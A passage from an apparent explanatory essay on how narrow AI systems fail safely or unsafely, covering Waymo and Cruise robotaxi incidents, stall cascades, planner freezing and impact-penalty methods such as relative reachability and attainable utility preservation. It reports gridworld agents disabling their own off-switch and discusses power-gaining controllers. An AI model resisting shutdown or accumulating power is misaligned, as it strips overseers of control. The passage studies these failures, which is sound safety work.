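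Waymo's other recalls also suggest that a car can recognise a situation and still respond wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads could detect that a lane might be too flooded to cross, yet slow down without stopping. In the autumn of 2025, cars stopped or began to stop for school buses, then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. American drivers must generally wait then because children may be crossing.

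NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the school-bus fault. Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. This caused no known trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could infer that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way. A person would see that the bus was standing still on purpose. The system detected the bus correctly and had a sensible rule about buses, but it misinterpreted what the bus was doing.

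A car may not need to understand children, policing and road maintenance to drive safely. To address the school-bus fault, Waymo stopped the rule about not impeding other vehicles from overriding the need to wait, and a car can follow that priority without any concept of a child. But engineers have to think of each such rule, while a driver who understands why buses stop can handle cases that nobody listed. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer, or if a police detour leads onto a freeway where the car is not allowed to drive. In the second case, the car must either disobey the police or leave its operational design domain.

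The ignorance that stops a narrow driving system from planning against people also makes it worse at understanding what they want from it on the road, which complicates the case for narrow systems. A developer could supply the missing knowledge by building the system on a more general model, but would lose some of the protection that ignorance provides.

### Closing the gaps one at a time

Hogan is nevertheless optimistic. He expects Waymo to solve these problems as they arise, "recall by recall", much as human drivers eventually learn what to do. A fleet can also learn faster than people, since one update reaches every car. Waymo traced the first known school-bus incident to 22 September 2025, and every affected car had the corrected software by 17 November, eight weeks later.

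How far this can go depends on how many different kinds of odd situation there are. Imagine that cars meet an odd situation once every 10,000 miles, and that engineers permanently fix each kind the first time it occurs. If each kind turns up once every L miles, then after M miles the share of odd situations that are still new is

e^(−M/L).

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd situation, each turning up once every 10 million miles on average. After Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, the chance that a given kind had not yet appeared would be about e^(−27), which is practically zero, so engineers who fixed each kind after the cars met it would have finished long ago. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each turning up once every billion miles, the cars still meet something odd every 10,000 miles, but that chance is e^(−0.271), or about 0.76, so about 76% of the odd situations they meet would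 still be new. Real roads have a mixture of common and rare oddities, and a company will fix the common ones first. Its early progress could therefore be fast even if many rare ones remain.

The calculation assumes that fixes work, but two of Waymo's did not fully work. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus update had been adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The inquiry has reached no finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That could mean later changes solved the problem, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

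The evidence on closed lanes is stronger, because the company's own notices describe incidents before and after the fix. The June filing lists 13 incidents over about five weeks in the spring. The November notice lists 11 over about six weeks in the autumn, all after every car had received the June update. The update may still have helped, since Waymo had more cars by autumn, and we can't compare the rates without knowing how many freeway miles they drove in each period. But it clearly left much of the problem unsolved, and three cars entered closed lanes only three days after the next update.

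One possible reason is that a trained network doesn't group situations the way engineers do. To an engineer, "a lane closed by cones" is one problem. For the network, a closure at night with widely spaced cones may have little in common with one in daylight beside a merging lane, so learning to handle one may not help with the other. Kovalenko and Redchych found something similar in office agents, which learned to ask for confirmation before using familiar tools but didn't do so with new ones. Waymo hasn't published enough about the autumn entries to show whether this is what happened.

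Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on two days, probably because several cars running the same software came to the same roadworks. Because the cars tend to repeat the same mistake, a company can warn the rest of its fleet as soon as one goes wrong. Waymo said in June that it had changed its operations to identify planned roadworks better and to let remote staff give more help to a car that entered them. Such measures do not require the car to understand the cones, but they depend on advance notice or on someone noticing the first mistake quickly.

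When a software fix isn't ready, a company can shrink the operational design domain. Waymo did this for both floods and freeways. In a letter about the flood recall, NHTSA notes that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as a temporary remedy, and that all affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026. A robotaxi that never uses freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whatever is wrong with its software, but it can still take people across town. This is probably the best practical argument for limiting an AI to one task, because people can withdraw the part that fails and keep the rest.

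Excluding certain conditions works well only when the car can reliably tell where they begin. Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map. Floods are harder because Waymo has to rely partly on the weather, which indicates only that a road might be under water. Waymo can't exclude traffic cones and officers directing traffic in a similar way, because a burst pipe or a power cut can put them on almost any city street within minutes. Its cars still drive on those streets, usually more slowly than on a freeway but much closer to pedestrians.

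## Can avoiding an accident cause harm?

When a driverless car cannot handle a situation, its last resort is to stop. This is usually sensible, because a stationary car does not run anyone over. But it still takes up road space that other people may need, so stopping can cause harm in the same way as a signal controller's no-op. The car can also hurt someone before it stops, by braking without warning or by moving to a place its software rates as safer.

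### What a car does when it cannot continue

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's technical requirements for fully automated vehicles, defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Under the original text, a car must try to reach this state when it gets to the edge of its operational design domain, when a failure prevents it from driving, or when it has an accident. Passengers must also be able to request it.

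The car then slows down, normally by no more than 4 metres per second each second, and warns other road users, for example with its hazard lights. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h takes about 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop. It must stop in the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road, and may leave only when either its self-checks or a person, on board or at a remote centre, has confirmed that the original problem has gone.

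Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a car meets the SAE standard's definition of a "minimal risk condition" if it is stopped and stable, even if the risk is not as low as possible.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The rules use the more modest term "mitigated risk condition". One of the two texts, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives participating countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The other text is a global technical regulation. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the United States and other countries must work it into their own rules before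 it has any effect there.

The UN rules specify when a car must reach the mitigated risk condition but not how it gets there or where it ends up. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance in which the possible end states range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. SAE, an engineering body, asks in its *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) for the guidance to make clear that a car leaving its operational design domain must aim for a safe and legal place. The rules also forbid unreasonable disruption to traffic. According to the UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), normal behaviour such as waiting at an unprotected turn would not break that rule.

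So each company must decide how to weigh stopping quickly against keeping the road clear, and defend its choices in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN negotiators preferred this approach to a single performance figure.

American federal guidance is voluntary, and NHTSA is updating it. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists behaviour after a crash and dealings with emergency crews among the possible chapters. The public can comment until at least July 2027.

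### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, badly injured a woman in San Francisco while it was trying to reach a minimal risk condition. Cruise commissioned a technical report from the engineering consultancy Exponent and a legal one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and Koopman combined the two reports' timelines. The times below are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit her.

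| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters a crosswalk against the signal. The robotaxi and a Nissan beside it are accelerating towards it from a green light. |
| −4.7 | She has crossed the robotaxi's lane and stops in the Nissan's, blocked by oncoming traffic. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering. |
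| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the woman underneath. |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins, because her body is resisting the car's motion. |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to the wheel slip and begins a gradual stop. |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest. |

The Nissan's driver, who fled, caused the first collision. The robotaxi could have avoided the second by braking as soon as the woman entered its lane, but it sped up slightly and braked hard only after the impact.

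The software then classified the collision as a side impact. Moving out of traffic is reasonable after a minor knock on the side, so the car stood still for a twentieth of a second and then started to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software also had the car's position wrong. The car was already in the lane next to the curb, so pulling over would have achieved little.

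A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified them as part of a person. She survived, but if the wheel had not slipped, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. This is a problem for any rule that lets a car's self-checks confirm that it is safe to move, because self-checks look for faults. The car's designers had not prepared it for a person trapped underneath. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

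Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the collision, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for them, and that no car should move after a collision until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that Cruise may have chosen an immediate pull-over because the public had criticised its cars for stopping and blocking traffic. If so, an attempt to avoid blocking traffic led to much worse harm.

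Koopman also advises readers to assume that both reports present events as favourably to Cruise as possible, since the company wanted to regain regulators' trust. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

### When every car asks for help at once

Waiting for a person works only if a person is free to answer. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major intersections, and videos showed Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Shortly after 7 p.m., Waymo announced that it had suspended service, Mission Local (2025) reported. The cars were back on the roads by Sunday afternoon.

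Waymo had prepared its cars for dark signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the cars treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that a move is safe. The company reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delayed cars added to the congestion.

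An invented fleet shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and the staff can answer 30 requests a minute. About 17 requests arrive each minute, so hardly any car waits for long. Then the lights fail, and each moving car asks once every ten minutes. At first 100 requests arrive each minute, and the queue grows until so many cars are standing still that the rest send only 30. If N cars are waiting, that happens when

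(1,000 − N) / 10 = 30, so N = 700.

At any moment, seven in ten cars are then blocking a street, and each stays there for about 23 minutes. The staff are working as fast as before, and each car's behavior is reasonable on its own.

Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings does not include how many attempts ended in a stall or how long those stalls lasted. We would need both to judge how well the cars performed. A car that crossed a dark junction after a 20-minute wait might count as a success on the company's measure, even if a bus was stuck behind it the whole time.

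Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, observes that staff may then have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if they handle each car's request separately, without a view of the whole street.

As the power cut continued, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. It later began updating the fleet's software to give each car more information about regional power cuts, so that a car could treat a dark signal as part of a wider power cut and cross with fewer requests for help. That should reduce the backlog next time, but an earthquake might cut the phone network as well as the power. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an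 earthquake, flood or fire.

### Cars in the way of emergency crews

Fire engines and ambulances often need other vehicles to move out of the way rather than stop. A driver who hears a siren may have to mount a kerb, reverse out of a narrow street or cross a red light slowly to let the crew through. A driverless car that meets hoses, flashing lights and people waving may not find any move that its software rates as safe, and if it stops, it blocks the crew.

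By early August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had counted 55 incidents that year of robotaxis getting in its way. The problem has continued since Cruise shut down. In July 2026, NHTSA described a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from their makers (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). That month, ABC7 San Francisco reported that the city's crews had complained about blocked routes and slower responses, and that a member of the city's Board of Supervisors wanted to fine the companies (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026).

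Human drivers also block fire engines, and neither the 2023 count nor the word "pattern" shows whether robotaxis do it more often. To compare them, we would need to know how often each does it per mile or per emergency call. A count of incidents also doesn't show whether a car delayed a crew by ten seconds or five minutes.

California requires companies that operate autonomous cars to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and police can cite the companies for moving violations by their cars (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits electronically. Companies must then direct their cars out of it within two minutes (Transport Topics, *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*). The emergency provisions took effect on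 1 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*).

An order to leave should help most with cars that are still driving normally, especially those that have not yet reached the fire. If a car has stopped because its software can't find a way forward, the order won't get it moving, and someone still has to guide it remotely or go and move it.

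### Why a cautious planner freezes

Robots that move through crowds have a similar problem, which Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). The *planner*, the part of the software that chooses a path, predicts where each person nearby might go and rejects any path that is too likely to cross theirs. Suppose ten people each have a 5% chance of stepping into a given path. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the planner allows a risk of at most 1%, it rejects that path and probably every other one too. The robot then stops or makes a needless detour, even though people walk through the same crowd without difficulty.

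Trautman and Krause argued that a robot can get stuck in a dense crowd because its planner treats people's paths as fixed, although people get through crowds by making room for each other. Predicting each person's path more accurately does not address this cause. Even if the planner knew exactly where everyone would walk if the robot were not there, the crowd might leave no gap wide enough for it.

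Their planner predicts all the paths together, including the robot's own. It starts from separate predictions and then reduces the probability of any combination that brings two of them close together. In essence, each pair contributes, at each moment, a factor of

1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h is a safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. With α at 0.99 and h at half a metre, the factor is 0.01 for two people in the same spot, about 0.4 at half a metre and 0.99 at a metre and a half. Combinations in which everyone shifts a little to let the robot through therefore become much more probable than those in which somebody walks into it. The robot follows its own part of a probable combination. On recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, this planner did about as well as the real pedestrians or better.

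Trautman and other colleagues later tested the idea over 488 runs with a real robot in a busy university cafeteria. In *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), they report that a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as their best cooperative planner. So ignoring cooperation made the robot less safe as well as slower.

The same problem arises when a robotaxi turns across busy traffic. Suppose one car passes every second on average, at random intervals, and the robotaxi needs a six-second gap. Its average wait will be about six and a half minutes. If approaching drivers slow down once it starts to turn, so that a three-second gap is enough, the average wait falls to 16 seconds. But some drivers will be looking at their phones and won't slow down. If the robotaxi's planner overestimates how often drivers give way, it will hit some who don't.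 Designers therefore have to measure how often drivers give way, and let the car abandon the turn when one doesn't.

### Braking for something that isn't there

A car can also stop too readily in free-flowing traffic. *False braking*, or phantom braking, happens when software mistakes something harmless, such as a shadow under a bridge, for a hazard and brakes hard. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas, which had human drivers, after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Driverless cars can brake unexpectedly too. In 2025, the robotaxi company Zoox recalled 258 vehicles for unexpected hard braking after two motorcyclists ran into the back of its cars.

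Some false braking is a sign of good design. If p is the probability that an object ahead is a person, a car should brake when

p × (harm of hitting a person) > (1 − p) × (harm of braking for nothing).

If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop, the car should brake whenever the chance that it would otherwise hit someone is above about 0.1%. This policy would be right even if most of the stops turned out to be unnecessary.

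The harm from braking needlessly, however, depends on what is behind the car. If two cars brake equally hard from the same speed to a stop, they will collide if the second driver's reaction time is longer than the time gap between them. A driver who follows one second behind and takes a second and a half to react will therefore hit the car in front, whether they are travelling at 30 mph or 70. A needless stop does almost no harm on an empty street but could kill someone if a motorcycle is close behind, so a braking system ought to require stronger evidence of a hazard when another vehicle is following closely.

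Waymo's cars have fewer rear-end collisions than human drivers would, though we might expect cautious cars to be hit from behind more often. These collisions make up a large share of Waymo's remaining injury crashes mostly because Waymo has cut the other types even more.

Jang's finding that automated cars were hit from behind eight times as often as they hit others can be misread in the same way. *Rise of the machines* reports reductions of 91% for hitting and 40% for being hit. If human drivers hit and are hit equally often, those reductions alone produce a ratio of 0.60 to 0.09, or nearly seven to one, even though both kinds of collision become less frequent.

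On current evidence, Waymo's braking habits have not raised the number of rear-end crashes above the human level, but they may still cause some of the crashes that occur. To find out, researchers would need to know how many of these crashes followed an unnecessary hard stop, which the total doesn't show.

### Is stopping still the right default?

Defenders of cautious stopping can reply that these cases are rare and that the alternative is usually worse. A car that can't interpret what is in front of it should not carry on at 40 mph in the hope that the road is clear. Waymo's cars brake and stop under these policies, and their low rate of serious crashes would be hard to explain if stopping regularly caused such crashes.

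This reply is convincing about collisions that involve the robotaxi itself, but weaker about harm to others. Waymo's published crash figures reflect the benefits of stopping but leave out much of the harm it can cause, such as when a patient's ambulance arrives late or two other cars collide while going around a stalled robotaxi.

The right kind of stop depends on the situation. After a collision with something the software can't identify, waiting a few seconds for remote staff would do little harm on a city street and might have spared the woman in San Francisco most of her injuries. On a fast road at night, a car that stays in its lane could be hit, so moving at once may be safer. In a power cut, cars waiting for staff can block a whole district, so they need a way to clear the road without them.

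To find out how often each policy is right, researchers would need a record of every unplanned stop, showing what triggered it, where and how long the car stood, what it did on the way there, and whether anyone had a near miss or an emergency crew had to go around it. They would also need to know how far the cars had driven, and have comparable figures for breakdowns and badly parked cars with human drivers. Companies could then replay the recorded stops in simulation and compare staying put, waiting ten seconds, and pulling over.

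The new UN rules will supply only part of this. They require companies to report when a car fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft, notes that companies don't have to report when a car reaches that condition in an unsafe place, or when it conflicts with other traffic on the way. A car that stopped across the entrance to a fire station could count as having reached a mitigated risk condition, and its maker would then not have to report the stop under that requirement.

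## How can low impact be written into an objective?

Engineers will leave something out of a signal controller's score, however many things they add to it. An impact penalty is a single extra term meant to cover everything they left out. The hard part is turning "how much the system changes the world" into a number that a computer can calculate.

### The world in which nobody switched the AI on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the goal of a low-impact AI as

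U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They wanted u to have an upper limit that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, while R has none. Otherwise the AI could always justify more impact by doing more of its task. The earlier target of an average wait under forty seconds would give u such a limit.

R compares the world where the AI is switched on (X) with the world where it never was (¬X). To make ¬X a real possibility, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI forecasts the future in both cases, and its impact is low if the two forecasts are similar.

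Comparing outcomes atom by atom would be useless, since every action moves atoms and the differences grow with time, sometimes into large events. In one of the paper's examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice instead of Bob partly because of the apricots in it, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want this to count as high impact, because any small thing could have decided such a close election. R therefore compares probabilities estimated beforehand, which an unpredictable effect hardly changes.

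To leave out the atoms, they describe the world by its answers to millions or billions of varied questions, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds with the same answers count as the same world. If V is one complete set of answers, a possible measure of impact is

R = max over all V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

One approach measures an AI's impact using a long and varied list of questions about the world, such as what the air pressure is in Dhaka. The impact is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one set of answers. The AI estimates these probabilities itself, so nobody has to look up the answers. The designers don't particularly want to protect the air pressure in Dhaka, but they hope that an AI can't gain great power without disturbing at least some items on the list. The list must exclude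 anything that directly reveals whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity consumption.

Taken literally, the formula can greatly understate an AI's impact when the list is long. Suppose there are 30 yes-or-no questions, and without the AI each answer is a coin toss. There are about a billion possible sets of answers, each with a probability of about one in a billion. If the AI forces ten of the answers to be "yes", about a million sets remain, each with a probability of about one in a million. R is then only about 0.000001, although the AI controls a third of the list. Comparing the questions one at a time would reveal the change, since the chance of a "yes" rises from 50% to 100% on ten of them. Armstrong and Levinstein offered the maximum only as an example and said that softer versions could also work.

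The choice of questions matters as well. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, repeat an argument against measuring impact by physical change alone. An AI might calculate that its actions will slightly unbalance the Earth and shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing everybody would be a trivial change compared with that amount of displaced mass. Designers therefore have to choose questions that reflect what people care about, although an impact penalty was supposed to spare them much of that work.

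A useful AI must also be allowed some impact. One option is to exclude its intended output, so that R compares only worlds in which the same message went out. This leaves the message unrestricted, and a message can be dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein also imagine two AIs that aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one calculating the horizontal position and the other the vertical. Each acts as if the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss anyway and giving the correct number would have almost no impact. Both therefore give the correct number, and the laser hits. This method fails if the AIs can move around and see each other.

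### A reward, a baseline and a weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put the idea into the terms of reinforcement learning. At each time step, the system receives

task reward − λ · d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and λ is the weight of the penalty, the same dial as μ above. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, observe that most published proposals fit this form. They differ in their baseline, their measure of deviation and their weight.

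For a signal controller that starts work at eight, the baseline could be the traffic at eight. It could also be the traffic as it would be now if the controller had sent no commands since eight, or if it had skipped only its latest command, which is called the *stepwise inaction* baseline. Each choice can create its own harmful incentives, such as an incentive to interfere with changes that other people make.

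Lindner and colleagues justify the penalty by splitting the reward designers want into one part for the task and another for everything else. Designers know the task well, but the second part has to cover anything that could go wrong. "Leave things as they are" is a rough substitute for that part because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, though it is only as good as the existing arrangement.

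The penalty's weight, λ, has to be high enough to prevent side effects but low enough to allow effects that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of one agent whose shortest path leads through a vase and another that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Suppose breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as a deviation of 2, the shortcut is worth 0.5 and the omelette is worth 10. With λ at 1, the first agent goes around the vase and the second makes the omelette. If λ is below 0.25, the first agent breaks the vase, and if it is above 5, the second doesn't make the omelette. A ban on all irreversible actions would rule out the omelette however valuable it was.

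### Counting lost options

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by which states of the world the system can still bring about. They define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and γ is a number no greater than 1. With γ at 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99, a state a hundred steps away has 0.37, and a state the system can never reach has 0.

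The simplest penalty would be 1 − reach(current state, baseline state), which is high when the agent can't easily return to the baseline. But if a room holds 100 vases, breaking one makes the baseline unreachable and brings the penalty to its maximum. The penalty then gives the agent no reason to spare the other 99.

*Relative reachability* instead looks at every possible state:

d = (1/n) · Σ max(reach(baseline, s) − reach(current, s), 0)

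The sum runs over all n possible states s. Each term is how much less able the system is to reach s, compared with the baseline, and "max(…, 0)" means that gains count as zero. Impact here is the average of these losses. Changing a traffic light hardly counts, because the controller can soon change it back. Raising a barrier that only a road crew can lower counts for much more, because the controller can no longer reach any state in which cars use that street.

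This measure does penalize breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but only about twice as much. Suppose the world consists of a hundred vases, each intact or broken, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase makes half of all possible states unreachable, so d is 0.5. Breaking a second brings it to 0.75, and breaking all hundred brings it almost to 1. The difference is small because the average treats all states as equally important. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

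The exact calculation is also impossible outside very small worlds, because it requires working out how reachable each state is from every other. Thirty road junctions with two settings each have about a billion combined states, even ignoring the cars, which makes about a billion billion pairs.

### Counting changes in what the system could achieve

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which uses a set of auxiliary goals, instead of all possible states, to measure impact. The system never pursues these goals, but it tracks how well it could achieve them and avoids actions that would greatly change this ability.

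For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward for that goal if the system takes action a in state s and from then on does its best at goal i. Rewards further in the future count a little less, as in ordinary training. Then

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

AUP reward = task reward − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Both sums run over the auxiliary goals. The penalty adds up how far the action moves each goal's attainable value, up or down, from its value after a no-op. Dividing by the scale cancels the units. Without that division, measuring every auxiliary goal in seconds instead of minutes would make the penalty sixty times larger.

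The method is meant for designers who expect to make mistakes in the task reward and correct them later. They need the corrected goal to remain achievable. They don't yet know what that goal is, but an action that makes many different goals harder to achieve will probably make that one harder too. For example, a robot that wrecks a factory machine makes it harder to produce any kind of widget.

AUP counts gains as impact because a system can become more dangerous by becoming more able. A controller that took over the city's bus depots could achieve most goals better than before, so AUP would penalise the takeover, while relative reachability would not. However, AUP also penalises harmless improvements. The two measures are otherwise closely related. Krakovna and colleagues explain that, under certain conditions, attainable utility becomes relative reachability if every possible state has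 an auxiliary goal and only losses are counted.

### A signal controller with an impact penalty

Suppose a traffic controller can do nothing, extend the green light on the main road, or raise a barrier that closes a side street until a crew lowers it. Closing the side street speeds up the main road most. The engineers choose three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the controller does nothing, so the scale is the sum of these values, 30. The numbers here are invented.

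| | No-op | Extend the green | Close the side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses on the main road keep to time | 10 | 10.4 | 13 |
| Ambulances get down the side street | 10 | 9.7 | 5 |
| Vans reach the market | 10 | 9.7 | 7 |
| Total shift from the no-op | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Task reward | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The AUP rewards are

extend the green: 1 − λ · 1/30

close the side street: 1.5 − λ · 11/30

and zero for the no-op. Without a penalty, the controller closes the street. At λ = 1.5 the two actions tie at 0.95, and above that the longer green wins. Above λ = 30 even the longer green scores less than zero, so the controller does nothing. If the penalty counted only losses, the closure's shift would fall to 8 and the green's to 0.6, and λ would have to exceed about 2 before the green won.

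A safe range from 1.5 to 30 is wide, but engineers can't calculate it without knowing the harmful actions in advance. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the system does something effective. The first action to beat the no-op is then the one with the most reward per unit of impact. Here that is the longer green, with a ratio of 1, compared with about 0.14 for the closure.

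Now suppose traffic on the main road is light, so extending the green earns only 0.1, and everything else stays the same. The closure now has the higher reward per unit of impact. At λ = 4 it scores 0.03, while the longer green scores −0.03. As the engineers lower the weight, the controller goes straight from doing nothing to closing the street, and no weight makes it choose the longer green. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that someone might reduce μ a million times while the AI did nothing, then skip the safe range entirely with the next reduction.

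### Random goals on small boards

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five *gridworlds*, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. On three, an agent heading for a goal could get a crate permanently stuck in a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. The other two tested whether AUP's penalty led to bad behaviour. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task. The researchers deducted 2 points from its final score for a side effect, but did not use that deduction in training.

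An agent without a penalty caused all three side effects. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead avoided the bad outcome on all five boards, even though its 30 auxiliary goals were random. Each goal assigned a random number between 0 and 1 to every state of the board. On the crate board, a simpler version of the agent succeeded with as few as five random goals. If goals were unrelated, researchers would have to generate an enormous number before one happened to reward leaving the crate where the agent could get it back. The success with five is good evidence that, at least on small boards, an action that spoils one goal tends to spoil many others.

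The off-switch board shows why it matters whether an impact penalty counts gains in an agent's options as well as losses. An agent that stays on can achieve more than one that is off, so disabling the switch increases its options. Relative reachability and one version of AUP penalized only losses, so their agents disabled the switch without penalty.

The simpler AUP agent, which didn't plan ahead, also disabled the switch. Suppose its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.996. Disabling the switch now makes this goal worth 250. Doing nothing now still leaves it worth 249, because the agent could disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. The planning agent avoids this error by comparing the results of each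 choice after several more steps of doing nothing, by which time the switch will have shut it down unless it was disabled.

The penalty's weight, λ, mattered here as well. Reaching the goal ended the game, after which every auxiliary goal was worth nothing, so the penalty equalled the scale and the agent's reward for finishing was 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished. Turner and colleagues mostly used 0.67. In their gridworld tests, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept whichever gave the best true performance. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best, but real designers could not choose a weight this way. The same limit applies to the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tuned.

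### Tests in the Game of Life

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of tests by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, is much harder than a gridworld, which has a few dozen states and one thing the agent can break. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid creating or destroying cells, and it can disturb a delicate pattern just by coming close. The tests score task performance and side effects separately. Agents trained in the ordinary way did the task well but caused large side effects.

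*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four of these tasks. The task reward ignored green cells, and the side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one green pattern adds about 4 to the score.

There were far too many states to give each a random value, so the researchers derived a goal from what appeared on the screen. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the screen into a single number, which became the only auxiliary goal. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal. It then trained on its task while λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, so that it could learn the task before side effects were heavily penalized.

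| Task | Side effects, relative to an agent with no penalty | Task reward, relative to the same agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Surprisingly, a penalty could raise the task reward. Agents trained for a limited time are rarely the best possible, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning. An agent trained with a cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its starting state, caused fewer side effects than the AUP agent on the second and fourth tasks but earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, it usually earned none, probably because the grid kept changing whatever the agent did.

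The paper also includes a separate set of runs on the first task to test different final weights. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the damage per unit of useful work.

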